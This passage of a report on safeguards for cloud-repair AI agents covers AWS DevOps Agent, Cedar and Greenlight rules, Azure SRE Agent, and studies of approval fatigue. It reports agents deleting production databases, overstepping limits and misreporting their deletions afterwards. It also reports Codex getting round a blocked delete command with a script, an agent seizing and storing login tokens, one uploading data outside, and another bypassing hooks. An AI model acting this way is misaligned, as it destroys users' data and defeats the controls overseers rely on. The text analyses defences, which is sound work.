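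Anthropic had warned about this kind of behaviour before the PocketOS incident. Its *System Card* (2026), published in February with Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking first. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic had also seen the model aggressively acquire authentication tokens during internal use.

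The system card includes a score for how often the model ignored explicit constraints in about 2,400 simulated investigations. Anthropic cautions that a low score is not a strong guarantee, because tests on this scale will miss very rare failures. If an agent broke an explicit rule in one task out of 10,000, a test of 2,400 tasks would miss the problem about four times in five, but a company whose agents carried out 200 tasks a day could expect a violation roughly every fifty days.

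Blocking specific commands is a stronger safeguard than a prompt, but it still leaves gaps. Grigorev recalls a post about a user who had blocked the standard command for deleting files. The coding agent Codex then wrote a Python script to delete them. The story is second-hand but plausible, because there are many ways to delete a file and a filter has to block them all.

### Why the confessions are weak evidence

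When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treats this answer as the agent's testimony about its own failure. Lemkin's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware.

But a language model cannot reliably look up what caused an earlier output. When asked for a reason, it generates new text from the conversation so far, which here included the deletion, the rules in the prompt and a user demanding an explanation. An apology that lists broken rules is a likely reply to that conversation, whatever caused the deletion.

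Several statements in the two agents' replies are wrong or doubtful. The rule Crane's agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway is not a git command. The agent called the deletion irreversible, but Railway reversed it. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis.

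Crane's agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If that assumption caused the deletion, clearer labels on production volumes might prevent a repeat. Labels would not help if the agent would have deleted the volume anyway, and its statement is not enough to establish which is true.

A log of the agent's actions, with times and exact requests, is much better evidence of what it did. To find out why, engineers could repeat the task many times in a copy of the environment and change one detail at a time, such as the volume's name or the error message. Neither Crane nor Lemkin reports such a test.

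### Defences that do not depend on the agent

Keeping production credentials away from development agents would have prevented all three deletions. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's records. Grigorev says he would use separate AWS accounts for development and production if he had a larger team, but considers this too much work for one person. He has split the two websites into separate Terraform projects, so one command can no longer destroy both. Separation fails if a credential works in both environments, as a token did in PocketOS's staging and production environments.

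The agent's request to Railway would have failed if its token had only allowed it to manage domains. But narrow permissions cannot prevent a mistake in a task that requires deletion. Grigorev wanted Claude to delete some resources, so Claude needed some permission to delete.

Operators can turn on deletion protection, which makes the cloud provider refuse to delete a resource until someone switches the protection off. Grigorev has enabled it in Terraform and AWS. It would probably have prevented the database's deletion in February, though Grigorev notes that anyone with enough access can disable it from the command line. An agent might also disable it after being refused a deletion, so the agent's role should not include permission to change the setting.

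Delayed deletion helps even when the permissions are wrong, if someone notices in time and the same credential cannot end the delay early. Crane noticed within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than enough. But with that delay, a deletion on a Friday afternoon becomes final on Sunday afternoon, before a company that closes for the weekend reopens. A longer delay costs more in storage and keeps data that the company may have good reason to erase.

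Backups are the last resort, so they must survive the deletion of the original. Crane objects that a copy stored with the volume is not a real backup, since one request can remove both. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a storage service that avoids this by keeping volume backups in a separate vault, from which a customer can restore a lost or deleted volume.

Grigorev now exports a copy of the database every night to storage that Terraform does not manage. He also described a nightly test that restores a backup and runs a query on it, to catch unusable backups before anyone needs them. The exports are in the same AWS account as the database, so an agent with broad enough access could delete both. A credential that can add backups but not delete them would prevent that. Nightly copies also omit any work done since the last copy. The backup Grigorev was counting on was made at 2 a.m.,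 21 hours before the deletion.

Some owners may not recover their data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased months of editing.

### What carries over to security repairs

These agents were doing development work, not responding to security findings. The strongest defence in these cases would have been to deny them access to production. Development agents can usually work without that access, but remediation agents often cannot, because the settings they repair are in production.

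Few security repairs require deleting stored data. A role that can remove firewall rules and close public storage buckets does not need permission to delete databases or backups. If a scanner finds an old, exposed copy of a database, the agent can cut off public access and leave the deletion to a person.

Stray credentials could be a bigger problem for remediation agents than for development agents. The agent at PocketOS found one working token, whereas an agent that cleans up leaked keys may handle them routinely. Disabling an AWS key requires only its identifier, so the operator can withhold the secret from the agent. If the agent must search files that contain secrets, the operator can restrict which outside services it can contact, so that it cannot use the keys it finds.

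Grigorev's mistake could also happen during a repair. An agent that fixes an open firewall rule through Terraform relies on the same kind of state file, and if it uses the wrong one, a small edit could produce a plan that replaces or deletes other resources. Terraform can save a plan in a machine-readable format, so a deployment pipeline can reject any plan that would delete a database, even if the agent and a hurried reviewer have both approved it.

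## AWS DevOps Agent: from advice to approved changes

AWS DevOps Agent investigates faults in customers' cloud systems and works out how to repair them. When AWS launched it in December 2025, it could only recommend repairs. Since 25 August 2026, it has also been able to make some repairs itself if a person approves each change. Unlike the agents that deleted databases, it gets write access for one approved operation at a time, and it refuses some operations altogether.

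### From preview to write access

AWS's launch announcement, *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate* (2025), described a new class of agents that work for hours or days without constant intervention. DevOps Agent went into public preview immediately, according to GeekWire's *Amazon unveils frontier agents, new chips and private AI factories*.

The agent acted autonomously only when investigating. In its documentation from that month, AWS told customers to grant the agent only read permissions, and none that would let it modify or delete resources. It also warned against restricting reads too tightly, because the cause of a fault may lie in a network or database outside the application. The default role excludes customers' business data. According to *AWS DevOps Agentの全体構造と設定箇所を図解してみた* (佐藤, 2026), a Japanese guide to the product's settings, the agent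 can read how a storage bucket is set up but not the files in it.

An alarm, a support ticket or an engineer's typed description can start an investigation. AWS's *Autonomous incident response* explains that the agent first compares a new incident with other active investigations, typically from the last 20 minutes, and links it to one of them if they seem related. Otherwise it examines the metrics, logs and recent code changes, settles on a root cause and offers to write a mitigation plan with the repair steps. Until August 2026, an engineer had to carry out those steps.

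AWS DevOps Agent became generally available at the end of March 2026. AWS's *Migrating from public preview to general availability* counts everything before 30 March as the preview. The release replaced the agent's permission policies, but the agent still only recommended changes. In June, AWS described the standard investigation role as read-only, and DevelopersIO's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026) found that the permissions for newly covered services were read-only too.

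### One approved change, step by step

To let the agent make changes, a customer must register a second role, the action role, in each account where changes may happen, and switch on a setting called "agent actions". If the setting is off, the agent only investigates and advises, even with the role in place.

Three days after the feature arrived, Takayama (2026) published *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, a test on a demonstration system from AWS. In one scenario, the system's private servers had lost their internet connection. These servers have no public address, so they send outgoing traffic through a NAT gateway, a shared device. The route to the gateway was missing from the route table, which lists where the network should send traffic for each range of addresses. The agent diagnosed the fault and wrote a mitigation plan that used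 CreateRoute, the control-plane call that adds a route.

Takayama then asked the agent, in its chat window, to carry out the plan. The agent paused and displayed an approval request. According to AWS's technical reference, *ApprovalAction*, the request carries identifiers for the paused run, and the answer returns them with either APPROVED or REJECTED so that the right run resumes.

When Takayama pressed "Approve", the service used temporary credentials that covered only the approved operation and called CreateRoute. Takayama saw the new route in the table in the AWS console and confirmed that the application was working again. The application check matters because a successful call shows only that AWS accepted the change.

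The technical reference lists "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject" as example button labels but does not define how much "Approve Broader" would cover. If it covers every route in a table, for instance, an operator who chooses it to save time also approves changes that nobody has proposed yet.

### Where the role and the session policy overlap

Two policies limit the temporary credentials, and AWS allows a call only if both allow it. One belongs to the action role and stays in force until the customer edits it. The other is a session policy, which the service supplies when it assumes the role and which expires with the credentials.

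*S* is small. It contains the operation and resources the operator approved, and the service can build it only from AWS's list of supported actions. *R* can be very large. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a ready-made policy for the action role, allows every AWS action except those in nine services that handle identities, accounts and credentials, and it still allows eight mostly read-only actions from those nine. A role with this policy could in principle delete databases or read stored passwords. AWS describes the role as a ceiling at which the agent never operates.

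In the other scenario, Takayama deleted a database's inbound firewall rule, which cut off the application. The agent found the cause and proposed restoring the rule, but it could not make the change. The role allowed the necessary call, but no session policy could include it because it was not on AWS's list.

| Requested change | Does the role allow it? | Can a session policy include it? | Outcome |
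|---|---|---|---|
| Add a route | Yes | Yes | Runs after approval |
| Add an inbound firewall rule | Yes | No | Refused |
| Add a route, under a custom role that lacks this permission | No | Yes | Fails even after approval |

AWS may have deliberately left out the firewall call to keep the agent from opening ports. But a missing firewall rule is also the accident that a security repair is most likely to cause. If a tool closed the port that the warehouse contractor uses, DevOps Agent could tell the company why the orders had stopped, but an engineer would have to restore the rule by hand. Takayama did not test whether the agent can remove a firewall rule. If it can, it is like the tools described earlier that can delete a rule but not restore it.

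The two limits also differ in who controls them. AWS's own service writes the session policy and passes it when it assumes the role, so a bug in that service could produce credentials that are too broad, but the customer's account would still enforce the role's policy. This is a good reason to replace the ready-made policy with one that lists only the repairs the company expects to approve. With the narrower policy, however, some approved repairs will fail during an incident because nobody foresaw them.

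Neither limit covers systems outside AWS. 佐藤 notes that connecting the agent to a GitHub organisation lets it read and write code, issues and pull requests unless the customer chooses the read-only option.

### What approval cannot unlock

According to the AWS documentation that Takayama cites, the agent refuses to delete resources, change permissions boundaries, or pass roles, even if the role allows the operation and an operator approves it. The agent explains each refusal and, where possible, describes how to make the change by hand.

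The agent cannot delete servers, storage buckets, database tables, functions or whole CloudFormation stacks. AWS believes a person should delete these using their own credentials. This stops the agent from performing the operation that caused the worst of the database incidents, but a person can still follow an agent's bad advice, as Grigorev did with the clean-up that Claude proposed.

A permissions boundary limits what a role can do, whatever its other policies allow. An administrator might put one on the agent's own role, so AWS does not let the agent change any permissions boundary.

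Passing a role means giving it to a service, which can then use the role's permissions. For example, a new server can start with a role attached, and any program on that server gets the role's permissions. An agent that could not read the customer records could start a server whose role allows it, and run a program there that copies them. The session policy would not stop the program, because it restricts only the agent's own credentials.

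The ready-made policy would already block two of the three actions the agent refuses, because boundaries and role passing belong to AWS's identity service, which the policy excludes. For these two, the agent's refusal protects customers who have written a more permissive policy themselves. The ready-made policy does allow deletion, so customers who use it rely more on the agent's refusal to prevent deletions.

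The ban on deletion does not cover every destructive change. According to 佐藤, the agent can add data to DynamoDB tables and change how many copies of a function may run at once. DynamoDB's ordinary command for adding a record replaces any existing record with the same key, and a function limited to zero copies stops running. Neither counts as a deletion, so the only safeguards against such changes are the approver and the limits the customer has set on the role's permissions.

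### The route through a pull request

Customers can also use the agent's findings without giving it an action role. AWS has published a sample system that turns each mitigation plan into a pull request, the standard way to propose an edit to code.

When DevOps Agent finishes a plan, it publishes an event. A small program fetches the plan and puts it in a queue, which starts a build job. The job runs the command-line version of Kiro without human input. Kiro edits the CloudFormation template or the application code on a separate branch, and the job opens a pull request that includes DevOps Agent's reasoning. A developer reviews the pull request, and if they merge it, the company's usual deployment pipeline applies the change.

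For the open database port, a pull request would correct both the file and the live firewall. If CloudFormation manages the network, a route added directly through an approved action would cause drift. However, a pull request can fix only what the company has described in code.

The sample allows Kiro to change at most three files and forbids it to add files, add dependencies, delete anything or touch the pipeline's own files. If the plan is unclear, Kiro is supposed to change nothing. These limits are written in a steering file, a set of instructions that works like any other prompt. The build job separately checks the number of files, the protected files and the syntax of the code. Those checks hold whatever Kiro does within the pull request, but they can still pass a harmful change, such as a template in valid YAML that opens a database to the whole internet.

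The weak point is the build job. Because nobody is there to answer prompts, AWS approves tools for reading, writing, searching and running shell commands in advance. A shell can run almost anything, including AWS commands under the build job's role, although AWS describes this setup as following least privilege. If that role can change production, Kiro can bypass the pull request. A company that copies the sample should give the build job access to the code repository and nothing in the live environment.

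### An approved route can still cause an outage

Suppose the company and its warehouse contractor are setting up a private link between their networks to replace their connection over the internet. The company's half is ready, but the contractor's is not. One morning orders arrive slowly, and DevOps Agent investigates. It finds the contractor's traffic on the public internet, discovers the private link, and proposes a route that sends traffic for the contractor's network through it.

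The role allows CreateRoute, and AWS supports it. The operator sees a sensibly explained request to add one route and approves it. AWS networks use the most specific route that matches an address, so the new route takes precedence over the general route to the internet. The database's replies to the contractor go into a link with nothing at the other end, and the orders stop. Everything else keeps working, so a check of the company's own website would pass.

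Every control in this example works as AWS designed it. The credentials allow only the approved route, but the approved route is wrong. Scoping permissions to one action stops an agent from doing anything the operator hasn't approved. It would have stopped the agent at PocketOS from using a token for website domains to delete a volume. It doesn't protect against an agent that misdiagnoses the fault when the operator accepts the diagnosis.

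AWS says that customers and partners in the preview reported root-cause accuracy of up to 94%. Even at 94%, six plans in a hundred would start from the wrong cause, and only the approver could notice. Better evidence on how well people catch such errors comes from Microsoft's competing agent.

The change would also be awkward to undo, because that means deleting the route, and AWS's examples of forbidden deletions do not make clear whether the agent may delete routes. If it may not, an engineer has to remove the route with their own credentials.

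An approval may also be out of date by the time someone gives it. The agent's run stays paused until somebody answers, and another engineer may change the network in the meantime. The message that returns the decision has no field for an expiry time or for the state of the route table when the agent read it. AWS may check these elsewhere in the service. If it does not, the agent could carry out a change based on an outdated route table, much as the delayed Enactor applied a plan that was no longer safe.

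A narrower role would not help here, since adding routes is a reasonable thing to let the agent do. A test from the contractor's side right after the change would reveal the fault, but only if the agent or the operator knew about the contractor.

### What a Cedar rule can prove

AWS sells another kind of control for agents that customers build themselves. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running such agents, and its gateway sits between an agent and its tools. The gateway checks each tool call against rules written in Cedar, an open-source language AWS developed for specifying who may do what.

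A company whose agent closes open database ports in staging might write this rule:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RemoveFirewallRule",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.environment == "staging" &&
  context.input.port == 5432
};
```

The rule lets any user's agent call the tool RemoveFirewallRule if the request names the staging environment and port 5432. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway blocks everything that no rule permits. A company can also write "forbid" rules, which override "permit" rules regardless of order. If it forbids all firewall changes during planned maintenance, the rule above has no effect until maintenance ends.

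Cedar has no loops, and its rules cannot change anything, so software can translate them into logical formulas and prove claims about every possible request. Suppose the company wants proof that this rule never permits a request that names production. A program called a solver looks for a counterexample, a request that satisfies the rule and has "production" as its environment. No counterexample can exist because the environment would have to equal both "staging" and "production", so the claim holds for every request, including those nobody thought to test.

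This kind of analysis is good at finding mistakes that people miss. In one of AWS's examples, a shop gives discounts on bulk orders but excludes limited-edition products. Somebody then limits the exclusion to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The added condition looks like a restriction, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar's analysis compares the two versions and reports that the new one is more permissive. It can also detect rules that permit everything, rules that can never permit anything, and a "forbid" that cancels a "permit" elsewhere.

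But the proof about the firewall rule covers only the contents of requests, which can be incorrect. AWS distinguishes facts from the user's login, which the model cannot alter, from tool inputs, which the model writes. In this rule the environment is a tool input, so an agent that mistakes a production firewall for a staging one will write "staging", as the agent at PocketOS might have done, and the gateway will allow the call. A safer rule would list the identifiers of the staging firewalls, because the identifier determines which firewall the tool changes.

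A proof also does not establish that an allowed action is wise, or that the company has thought of every exception. For example, closing the port might waste the time of a partner who is testing a new system against the staging database that week. Blocking by default helps when somebody forgets to permit something useful, because the agent fails to act and somebody complains, but it does not stop the agent from doing something harmful that somebody forgot to forbid within a permitted tool.

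Like the AWS-managed tool server described earlier, the gateway has no effect on commands an agent runs in a shell, so the company needs narrow roles as well as Cedar rules.

### What Greenlight adds

AWS does not appear to have changed DevOps Agent's approval requirement at re:Invent, its annual conference, in December 2026. Its main announcement there on controlling agents was AWS Greenlight, which is meant to let companies run agents without a person checking each step. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Greenlight went into preview on 1 December.

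Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, argued for it with a calculation quoted in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026). He said an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps would complete a 1,000-step task only about 35% of the time. The correct figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, assuming that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the task.

Greenlight can stop only errors that break a rule. If half of the errors did so, and the agent recovered from every refusal, the success rate would rise to 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. Greenlight would not stop the bad route to the contractor unless somebody had written a rule about that link.

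*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Greenlight works. A team selects material such as security standards, written procedures and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicts between the rules and for ways the agent could exceed its approved access. Before accepting a change to the rules, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. The approved rules run in AgentCore's gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, where the agent cannot edit them.

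Much of this resembles what AWS already offered with Cedar. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), identifies three additions. The solver checks every order in which an agent might call its tools. Rules can depend on what has already happened in the task. The service also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as reading customer records and sending data to an outside address.

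Rules that allow an action only after certain earlier steps would be useful for repairs. For example, a company could let an agent delete a firewall rule only after saving its exact contents, so that a mistake would be much easier to reverse. But Dickson points out that the analysis assumes each tool accurately reports what it did. If the tool that saves the firewall rule reports success but has written an empty file, the agent can meet the requirement and still leave nobody able to restore the firewall.

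Dickson lists other limits, several of which AWS acknowledges in its documentation. Some checks end without an answer. A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another, so a rule about "production" would miss a system labelled "prod". The access check covers only the gateway a customer names and does not rule out the agent reaching a different one.

The hardest part is probably writing the rules. Dickson observes that many companies' policies exist only in old folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or as exceptions that nobody wrote down. The contractor's dependence on an open port is one such unwritten exception. A language model cannot draft a rule about it from documents that do not mention it, and the solver can show only that the rules are consistent with one another, not that they are right. AWS's *Prove it part 2* warns that "determinism is not correctness"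 and that a proof holds only relative to the rules supplied. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Garman told AWS's partner companies that customers would need their help to put the new tools into use.

Another analyst in the CBINEWS report, Shashi Bellamkonda, notes that people who approve every action eventually miss things, whereas a precise rule applies each time. That is a fair argument for moving some of the work from approving actions to approving rules, but doing so makes a careless approval more harmful. An operator who approves one bad route in DevOps Agent breaks one connection, while a team that accepts a bad rule in Greenlight permits the same mistake every time an agent makes it, until somebody notices. The risk is greater when the service proposes new rules from records of the agent's recent activity, because a reviewer may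 mistake something the agent often does for something the business requires.

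## Azure SRE Agent: moving from review to autonomous mode

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in systems that run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. AWS's agent needs a person's approval for every change, but Microsoft lets customers turn approval off. Microsoft suggests that customers do this gradually, as the agent builds a record of good proposals. This approach, known as graduated autonomy, works only if past approvals are good evidence that future changes will be safe.

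When Microsoft made the agent generally available in March 2026, it was running more than 1,300 instances on its own services and said they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. The announcement gives no figure for repairs that went wrong.

### Modes and permissions

Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings. In review mode, the agent proposes a change, such as restarting an application, and waits for someone to press "Approve" or "Deny". In autonomous mode, it makes changes without waiting for approval. Customers choose a mode for each scheduled task and each response plan, which covers one type of incident. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, other engineers can ask for a repair, but only the agent's administrators can approve changes.

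The mode controls whether the agent asks first, while its permissions control what it can change. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* explains that Azure creates an account for the agent, and the customer gives that account either Reader or Privileged access to chosen groups of resources. If the account lacks permission for a change, the agent asks an administrator to lend it theirs:

| The agent's own access | Change in Review mode | Change in Autonomous mode |
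|---|---|---|
| Can make the change | Asks for approval, then acts | Acts and reports |
| Cannot make the change | Asks for approval and for an administrator's credentials | Asks for an administrator's credentials |

An agent with Reader access can therefore do more than recommend changes if an administrator lends it credentials with write access, which takes one click. In what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, the agent reuses those credentials for every operation in the task, so one click may authorize several changes.

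Review mode applies to operations on Azure infrastructure, but the agent can send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval. Customers can also set rules for individual tools. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, a tool with an "allow" rule runs immediately, even in Review mode. Any user can add such a rule for a single conversation, although only administrators can approve individual changes. An "ask" rule has no effect in Autonomous mode, because the system approves the request automatically.

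A "deny" rule applies in both review and autonomous mode unless an administrator's hook overrides it. Hooks are custom checks that run before or after the agent uses a tool. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* warns that if a hook crashes, the tool runs anyway by default, so customers who rely on a hook for security should change that setting.

### What the system blocks

Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* says the agent can run any command that a person can run in az, Azure's command-line tool, as long as its permissions allow it. One listed example assigns roles, which could give other people or programs more access.

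In both modes, the agent never runs "delete" or "remove" commands, or any command for Key Vault, where customers store passwords and keys. It also cannot modify a resource that has a read-only lock.

The ban on deletion blocks delete commands but not other commands that have the same effect. If the company with the open database port used Azure, the agent could not delete the firewall rule, but with enough permission it could change the rule from "allow" to "deny". That would close the port and cut off the warehouse contractor just as a deletion would. The change would be easier to reverse, though, because the rest of the rule would still be there.

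### Which tasks Microsoft would automate

Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts. It recommends Autonomous mode for daily health checks, cost and usage reports, and incidents in staging and development. Health checks and reports mostly read data, so a mistake in one usually does little damage. The open database port would normally be reported as a security alert, so an administrator would make the decision.

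The defaults have moved away from this advice. In Microsoft's documentation from March 2026, new incident plans started in Review mode, and no plan could have more autonomy than the agent's overall setting, which was also Review by default. By October, new incident plans started in Autonomous mode, and the overall setting applied mainly to plans without a mode of their own. A customer who sets up a plan for production incidents now has to select Review to follow Microsoft's recommendation. New agents still start with Reader access, so they cannot change much until someone grants them more.

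Microsoft advises customers to decide what else to automate by starting in Review mode and watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks. They can then switch the patterns they always approve to Autonomous.

### What 60 good proposals show

Suppose the agent proposes 60 restarts of an overloaded application in four weeks, and every proposal is right. If each proposal independently has a probability *p* of being bad, the chance of seeing no bad ones in 60 is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.9%. A common shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials, which here gives 3/60, or 5%.

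Whether 5% is good enough depends on how much damage a failure does. In Microsoft's example, a restart may take an application down for 30 to 60 seconds. If one restart in twenty were unnecessary, that would average at most three seconds of unnecessary downtime per restart. Most companies would accept that, but few would accept shutting down the wrong production server one time in twenty.

Sixty proposals also provide very little evidence about rare failures, which even Anthropic's 2,400 simulated tasks could miss. If one restart in 500 corrupts customer data, the company has an 89% chance of seeing no corruption in 60 restarts. To lower the upper bound to one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 proposals without a bad one, which would take nearly four years at this rate.

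Real proposals are often not independent. If six underlying faults caused ten restarts each, the company has in effect seen six cases, and the upper bound rises to 39%. Choosing patterns for their perfect records can also select patterns that were just lucky. Suppose 20 patterns produce ten proposals each, and 5% of the proposals in every pattern are bad. On average, 12 of the patterns will have a perfect record by luck, though they are no safer than the other eight.

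The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, published on 21 August 2026, Microsoft engineering manager Sanchit Mehta describes what can happen when they change. Microsoft had told the agent to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. During one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down. Past shutdowns that had passed all five checks did not show that skipping two of them was safe.

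### How carefully people approve changes

The calculation started from 60 proposals that were known to be good. In practice, the company may know only that an administrator approved them.

Approvals are less reliable when reviewers rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it (automation bias), or when they lose attention from answering too many requests (approval fatigue).

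Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. But rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers another approach, whereas a permission prompt usually concerns one routine command.

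The August article also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier, which decides whether to block each action, stopped 89% of the same commands.

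Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, which probably matters. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts worked on tasks like those in their own jobs. An administrator responsible for a production system would probably catch more than 13.6%.

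But developers also report approving actions carelessly in their own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The seven types included changes to infrastructure and production settings. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more without close review. If the same is true of cloud operators, those most inclined to switch to Autonomous mode may have the least informative approval records. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, although people probably understate their carelessness more often than they exaggerate it.

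Effort also affects how carefully people check an AI's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. In Microsoft's example of Review mode, an alert arrives at 3:47 a.m. The administrator can approve a restart with one click, while denying it may mean getting up to find the fault.

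Some approval prompts give people too little information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effects clear. For example, a prompt to run a setup script does not show what the script will do. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected exact code changes were less likely to approve infrastructure changes without scrutiny, so a preview of the new settings might help administrators.

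Writing rules in advance may not solve the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions (Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026). Rules that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

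### Telling good proposals from careless approval

A high approval rate can mean that the proposals are good or that nobody is reading them. Suppose reviewers approve every good proposal. If *b* is the share of proposals that are bad and *c* is the share of bad ones that reviewers catch, the approval rate is 1 − *bc*. A rate of 97% could mean that 3% of proposals are bad and reviewers catch them all. If they catch only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the same rate would mean that 22% are bad. The true share for Claude Code is probably well below 22%, since users also reject harmless commands, but it can't be calculated from the approval rate alone.

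The same problem affects the 60 restarts. Sixty approvals in a row put an upper bound of about 5% on *bc*, the share of proposals that are bad and get caught, but not on *b*, the share that are bad. If the administrator catches 13.6% of bad proposals, as many as 36% of the restarts could have been mistakes, unless the damage was obvious afterwards.

The company could measure *c* by planting bad proposals, as Anthropic did. It could occasionally show the administrator a request to restart the wrong server, make sure the request cannot run, and record whether the administrator approves it. It could also have a second engineer judge a random sample of approved proposals without seeing the first decision. If the second engineer rejects many of them, the approvals are poor evidence.

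The company can also check outcomes, such as whether the fault came back, whether anyone reversed the change, and whether another team reported a problem in the following weeks. This works well for restarts, which succeed or fail quickly, but less well for firewall changes, whose effects may not show for days. Administrators' response times are weaker evidence. An approval after two seconds suggests that nobody read the proposal, but a slow one may only mean that the administrator was away.

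Even a careful approval may not apply to the next case. In a demonstration on Microsoft's community site, the agent offered three ways to restore a web application's access to its database. The user approved the fastest, which turned on public network access to the database server and added a firewall rule for traffic from Azure services. In comparing the options, the agent recommended that one for non-production systems and a narrower firewall rule for production. The choice was reasonable in a demonstration, but if a company treated it as an approved pattern, the agent could automatically expose production databases. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

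### Microsoft's case for limiting the environment

Mehta would keep human review for irreversible, high-consequence actions and make many others safe enough to run unattended by enforcing limits outside the agent's control. Mehta argues against adding more approvals because, if every meaningful action needs one, "the human is still operating the system one click at a time".

A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) supports part of this argument. The simulated reviewer is reliable for the first 25 requests and then makes more and more mistakes. Sending every action for review let through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions went to review. The simulation shows how extra requests can make a system less safe, but the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan did not test it on people.

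Two other incidents from Mehta's article show what limits on the environment can achieve. In an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the source code of the software that controlled it, reconstructed the login procedure, and prompted a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens for later use. Human involvement did not prevent this, because the researcher gave the agent the help it needed. In the other incident, the agent had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it uploaded the test image to a free online text-recognition service.

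Microsoft responded by moving the agent's tools and the code it writes into a separate virtual machine, which cannot reach the controlling software and can connect only to permitted internet destinations. Programs in that machine never hold real credentials. They send a placeholder, and a proxy outside the machine replaces it with a credential for one operation at one destination. With these limits, the agent could still attempt the upload or look for tokens to save, but it would fail.

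They would not have prevented the virtual machine's shutdown, because the agent was allowed to shut machines down. For such cases, Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and whether the evidence is current. Low-risk actions go ahead, and the others wait for a person. Mehta calls this the least settled part of the design and gives no error rates.

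Anthropic's classifier does a similar job. In the March tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

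Mehta writes that, for now, Microsoft requires human approval for every change in its own production environment and blocks deletions. That is stricter than the Autonomous default for customers' new incident plans. Customers may not get all the network limits by default either. Microsoft's *Security overview* describes the separate virtual machine and the proxy as part of the product, but in June 2026 its *Network integration* listed unrestricted outbound access as the default and recommended a more controlled setting for production.

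Limits on the environment can also have gaps. Mehta reports that the agent could take an action blocked in one tool by using another route that bypassed the hooks, until Microsoft closed that route. The planned guard could check the traffic logs before the agent closed the database port, but if the contractor had sent no orders that week, even current logs would not show that anyone needed the port.

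## STRATUS and other research agents that can undo their changes

AWS and Microsoft mainly rely on limits set before their agents act. If an agent could reliably undo its changes, a mistake would waste only the time needed to reverse it, and operators might not need to approve each change. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that repairs faults in cloud systems without asking for approval and reverses its own failed attempts.

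### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

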